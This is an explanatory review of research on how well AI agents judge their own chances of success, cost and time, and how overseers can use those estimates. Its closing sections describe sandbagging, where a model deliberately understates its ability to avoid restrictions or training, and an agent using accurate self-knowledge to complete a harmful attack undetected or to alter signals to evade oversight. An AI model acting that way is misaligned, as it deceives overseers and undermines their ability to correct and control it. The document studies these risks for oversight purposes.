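In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and estimate their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average AUROC of these estimates was no higher than 0.60. It stayed below 0.70 until the work was 90% done, then jumped to 0.85 at the end. The models were overconfident throughout. At the halfway point, their average estimate was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

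Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. An agent may be confident in a line of search that it soon abandons, or doubtful just before it finds a better one. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5. Confidence became more closely related to the outcome after the last change, even among questions of similar difficulty. On command-line tasks, where commands change files and early choices are harder to abandon, agents switched direction less often. Three models already had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through those tasks.

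However, the halfway point is known only once the task ends. A user watching an agent at step 20 can't tell whether it will finish at step 25 or step 80, so the estimates would be somewhat harder to use in practice than these figures suggest.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three possible sources of a good AUROC partway through a task. The task may be easy, the attempt may be near its end, or this attempt may be going well. Only the last requires the agent to judge its own progress. Researchers can isolate it by running each task several times and comparing successful with failed attempts at the same task and step.

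The other two sources can have large effects. In recordings of a small agent in three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. The agent's own confidence was near chance before it was trained to predict the outcome, and reached 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 afterwards. When Hathidara trained the agent on live attempts, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder.

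The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues compares all tasks at the same step, which removes most of the effect of being near the end. But each model attempted each task only once, so the AUROC may reflect little more than which tasks are hard. Li and colleagues ran every question eight times per model, so their data could show how much of the final 0.85 remains when comparing only attempts at the same question.

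### Forecasts of cost and time

The rule for continuing also depends on the remaining cost, which agents forecast poorly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked eight models to inspect 500 software tasks and predict how many tokens they would use on each. The predictions had correlations of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, so a low chance of success often goes with high token use.

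A trial run can be more informative than asking the model for a prediction. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a statistical model used measurements from one run of a new task to predict the task's cost under other settings. Predicted and actual costs had a correlation of 0.72. The test covered only five tasks, and the trial run adds to the total cost.

The newest models in these studies made the opposite error about time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then measured the actual times with no time limit. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. But the forecasts rose almost in proportion to the actual times. GPT-5.6 Sol's were consistently about three times the actual time, so a user could correct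 them by dividing by three. These results cover only time, so they don't show whether the newest models are still overconfident about success.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete attempts by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. They then replayed each attempt one step at a time to the model that produced it, asking it either to give a range for the remaining cost or to declare that success was no longer possible. Every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it on every kind of task. On attempts that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

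Although these warnings came late, stopping an agent when it declared success impossible still saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. By the rule for continuing, this is worthwhile when tokens are expensive compared with the value of a finished task.

An agent may not stop by itself even when it has the information to do so. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recognised useless search results but rarely stopped because of them. Telling the agents how many useless results they had seen made little difference. The paper recommends that the software running the agent count these judgments and enforce a stop, although such a rule can stop the agent just before a useful result arrives.

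## What overseers can do with a model's self-assessment

An overseer is the person or software responsible for a model's work. A self-assessment can help the overseer decide whether the model should answer, whether a person should take over, which outputs to check first, and whether to believe a model that reports it can't do something. These decisions depend on different properties of the self-assessments, so a model's self-assessments may be useful for one decision but poor for another.

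### Answering, declining and handing over

The rule for attempting a task also applies to answering a question, so the model answers only if its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold. Overconfidence does harm when it raises an estimate from below the threshold to above it. Discrimination, or how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, determines how many right answers the model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones.

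Whether a model should hand a task to a person also depends on the person's success rate and cost. Suppose a finished task is worth $20, and a person succeeds 90% of the time and costs $5. Handing over is then worth $13 on average, so the model should keep the task only if its own chance of success exceeds 65%. A model that overestimates its chance by 20 points would keep a task it has a 50% chance of finishing, and lose $3 on average compared with handing it over.

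This calculation assumes that the person does equally well on every task. But much of a model's confidence reflects how hard a question is for everyone, so the tasks it hands over may be hard for people too. If the model has a 40% chance of success on a task and the person has only a 60% chance, keeping the task is worth $8 and handing it over is worth $7. The overseer therefore needs to know how often people succeed on the tasks the model hands over, which may be well below their usual rate. A person helps most when they can get information the model lacks. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that replies "I don't know" when key patient details are missing, which sends the case to a clinician.

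### A hundred reviews for a thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to review 100. The overseer starts with the outputs the model is least sure of. Each of the four hypothetical models below uses only two levels of confidence.

| Model | Lower and higher confidence | Outputs with the lower one | Failures among them | Overconfidence | AUROC | Failures found in 100 reviews |
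|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, 95% | 100 | 80 | +10 | 0.69 | 80 |
| B | 45%, 95% | 100 | 25 | +10 | 0.52 | 25 |
| C | 25%, 75% | 100 | 80 | −10 | 0.69 | 80 |
| D | 85%, 95% | 500 | 160 | +10 | 0.69 | 32 |

Models A and B are equally overconfident, but reviewers find 80 of A's failures and only 25 of B's. They would find 20 if they picked outputs at random. Models A and C differ by 20 points in overconfidence, yet reviewers find the same 80 failures, because when the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of a model's estimates affects which outputs are reviewed.

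The level of confidence matters if the overseer instead reviews every output below a set threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the overseer reviews 100 of A's outputs and all 1,000 of C's. The level also matters when some failures would do more damage than others, because the overseer should then multiply each output's chance of failure by the damage that failure would do. An output with a 5% chance of losing $10,000 should be checked before one with a 40% chance of losing $100, because its expected loss is $500 rather than $40.

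Model D has the same AUROC as A, but an overseer who reviews 100 outputs finds fewer than half as many failures with D, because D's low confidence ratings are spread over 500 outputs. With 500 reviews, the overseer would find 160 failures with D and about 133 with A. An overseer who knows the review budget should compare models by the number of failures found within it, not by AUROC.

### What past records can correct

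An operator with records of model A can see that its outputs succeed 20% of the time when it states a 45% chance of success, and 87% of the time when it states 95%. Replacing the stated figures with these rates removes the bias. Subtracting 10 points from every estimate would correct the average but leave the 45% estimate 15 points too high.

The same correction turns model B's 45% and 95% into 75% and 81%. These figures are accurate, so a rule with a threshold can use them safely. But the outputs are still in the same order, so 100 reviews still find 25 failures. This kind of correction can reverse the order if the records show that the model is right more often when it is less confident, but it cannot separate two outputs to which the model gave the same confidence. Separating them requires other information, such as a record of which subjects B fails in or another model's forecast.

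The records must also cover outputs that the model was sure of. An overseer who reviews only the 100 least confident outputs can't tell how often the other 900 fail. If the overseer of model A uses 20 of the 100 reviews on outputs picked at random from the rest, they find about 67 failures instead of 80. But after ten such batches, they can use the 200 random reviews to estimate how often the remaining outputs fail, to within about 5 percentage points.

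### Checks in the wrong place

Regression artifacts can undo this work. Suppose five equally able models take a 30-question test. Each model has 60% confidence in a tenth of its outputs and 76% in the rest, and both figures are accurate. Luck alone will typically put the lowest scorer about 9 points below its ability and the highest about 9 points above. The operator concludes that the worst model is overconfident and the best one underconfident, and shifts their already accurate confidence by 9 points in opposite directions.

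The operator then reviews 100 of 1,000 outputs, 500 of which came from each of these two models. With the original estimates, the operator would review the 100 outputs rated 60% and find 40 failures. After the correction, the operator reviews 100 outputs from the lowest scorer and none from the highest, and finds 32 failures.

A model that really fails more often needs more checks, whether or not it overestimates itself. An operator who believes that weak models lack insight may also ignore their confidence ratings, which may still be useful. If model A were one of these weak models, an operator who ignored its ratings and checked at random would find 20 failures instead of 80.

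Unreliable tests can just as easily hide real overconfidence. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every subject but gets only half of its tax questions right. Its true slope of overconfidence on ability is −1. If an operator ranks the subjects by one short test and measures overconfidence on another, and each test has a reliability of 0.2, the slope will come out at about −0.2. The operator may then conclude that the model knows its weak subjects. If the operator drops the separate checks on tax and reviews only outputs with stated confidence below 70%, no tax answer will be reviewed, and 100 out of 200 tax answers will go out wrong.

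### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often models answer when they should decline. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, and it amounts to

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

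These rates don't account for each model's knowledge, so the next table converts them into results per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is inferred from its overall score of 48, assuming that the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This formula fits the scores of both Gemini models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
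| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Which model to use depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. Carbon guesses almost three times as often as Argon, but Argon is the better choice only if the harm is more than about four times the benefit. Opus 5.5 is better than Carbon only if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit.

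A low rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't prove poor self-knowledge either. GPT-6.2 Astra may fail to recognize which questions it can't answer, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. In the second case, a reviewer could still use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The rate can't distinguish these cases, but asking the model how confident it is in each answer, as a percentage, could.

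Incentives may explain some of the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and answers a fifth of the rest wrongly instead of abstaining, an extra answer raises its index score only if that answer has more than about a 56% chance of being right.

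Developers also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then 2%. A small change in the model could not explain the large gap between these figures and Artificial Analysis's 50%, so an overseer should check the denominator of a published rate before relying on it.

### When the right answer is missing

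An overseer also needs a model to notice when a question has no good answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as correct. A confident error was a wrong choice with stated confidence above 80%.

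| Model | Overconfidence, ordinary questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Overconfidence, altered questions | Confident errors, altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2 | 19% | +50 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | +13 | 38% | +48 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | +20 | 37% | +50 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | +16 | 16% | +81 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | +49 | 24% | +76 | 76% |

GPT-5 declined half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%. An overseer who reviewed every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would catch about 77% of GPT-5's wrong choices and 31% of GPT-4o's. So GPT-4o is better for an overseer who relies on the model to decline, but GPT-5 is better for one who uses its confidence. With GPT-5, though, this threshold would probably send many right answers to review as well, because its average confidence on ordinary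 questions is close to 80%.

The experiment removed the correct answer from the options but left the patient's details intact. A model that worked out the right drug and didn't find it listed had enough information, so "insufficient information" was not really true. Some wrong choices may have been attempts to pick the nearest remaining option. The results show how models respond when a form doesn't contain the right answer, which is a real problem in software, but not how they respond to an incomplete medical history.

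In another part of the study, the prompt warned that details might be missing, although none were. Accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same. Confidence also hardly changed, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure.

Llama 3 8B's reported rate of confident errors is higher than its overall error rate of 80%, probably because unusable replies were counted differently in the two figures. The model's written confidence averaged 97%, but the probability it assigned to its chosen option averaged only 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the 28% figure is right, an overseer with access to the probabilities would have had a warning that was missing from the written confidence.

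### Carrying a correction to other tasks

GPT-5 was overconfident by 50 points on the altered medical questions. An operator who had tested it only on the ordinary questions from the same exam would have concluded that its confidence needed no correction.

A correction based on one task can make a model's confidence less accurate on another. GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50 percentage points on Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles. Subtracting 50 points from its confidence on their reading questions would lower it to about 30%, although the model gets 93% of them right.

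The ranking of a model's estimates sometimes carries over to a new task better than their level, as it did when Xiao and colleagues moved their forecaster from exam questions to trivia. Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. Anthropic's trivia-trained model was much worse at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't when tested on school mathematics. Liu and colleagues report that models are particularly poor at predicting difficulty on hard or unfamiliar tasks, and suggest that self-assessment may be specific to the task.

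Overseers also need new records for each new version of a model. Artificial Analysis's guessing rate for OpenAI's Astra rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. An operator who kept using the old corrections would have assumed that the model's confidence was unchanged even though its guessing rate had risen.

### Reports that a task is beyond the model

When a model reports that it can't do a task, its usual calibration and AUROC are a poor guide to whether the report is true. The model may have a reason to understate its ability, for example if a high score would lead to restrictions or further training. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. Calibration and AUROC measured on tasks where the model had nothing to gain from misreporting can't predict how it will report when it has something to gain.

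One success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure may mean that it lacked the skill, was prompted badly or did not try. An overseer can have the model attempt a random 50 of the tasks it declined. If it solves 20, it has been declining work it could do. If it solves none, then assuming it tried, its success rate on the declined tasks as a whole is probably below 6%.

The wording of instructions can affect a model's self-assessment even when the model has no motive to mislead. In a test of office work, Artificial Analysis lets agents abandon a task they judge impossible, but tells them not to do so just because the task is difficult. That instruction may lead an agent to persist with tasks it would otherwise abandon.

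Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes sandbagging easier to detect. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of 100 tasks, believes it can solve 90%, and wants to score 50%. It makes an honest attempt at 56 tasks, expecting to solve about 50, and solves only 39. An overseer who expected a score near 50 might become suspicious. But this helps only if the overseer has an independent idea of what the score should be. A model that only wants to stay below a limit can undershoot its target by 11 points and still succeed.

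### Whether better self-knowledge is safer

Delegating tasks to a model is safer when the model can judge its own competence more accurately. An agent that can identify the tasks it would fail can leave them to a person before it deletes a file or sends a wrong payment, and the overseer can focus reviews on the outputs that need them.

The same ability helps an agent pursuing a harmful goal, whether its own or a user's. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. Suppose an agent needs five harmful actions to succeed, any failure exposes it, and only a fifth of the available actions would work. Picking at random gives it about a one in 3,000 chance of completing all five, but if it can pick actions that work 90% of the time, its chance rises to 59%.

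The danger in this example comes from discrimination, the agent's ability to tell which tasks it will succeed at. An agent that knew only its average success rate of 20% would have good reason not to begin, and an overconfident agent would probably begin and be caught. Barkan and colleagues conclude that models' poor self-knowledge currently limits several kinds of risk, but warn that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. Liu and colleagues add that a model with better control of its own processes might alter its outputs or internal signals to evade oversight.

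Overseers can get some of the benefit of better self-knowledge without training the agent to have it. Outside forecasters with the same records have predicted whether a model's answers would be right about as well as the model itself, so an operator can run a separate forecaster and keep its estimates from the agent. This protects less against a malicious user, who could build a forecaster too. That user would need records of attempts at the harmful task, and real failures risk detection. A realistic practice environment would let the user collect those records without that risk.

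How well agents judge their chances on ordinary coding tasks may not predict how well they judge them on harmful tasks, so the latter needs to be measured separately. Barkan and colleagues propose extending their experiments to tests of dangerous capabilities and using the results to quantify the risk.
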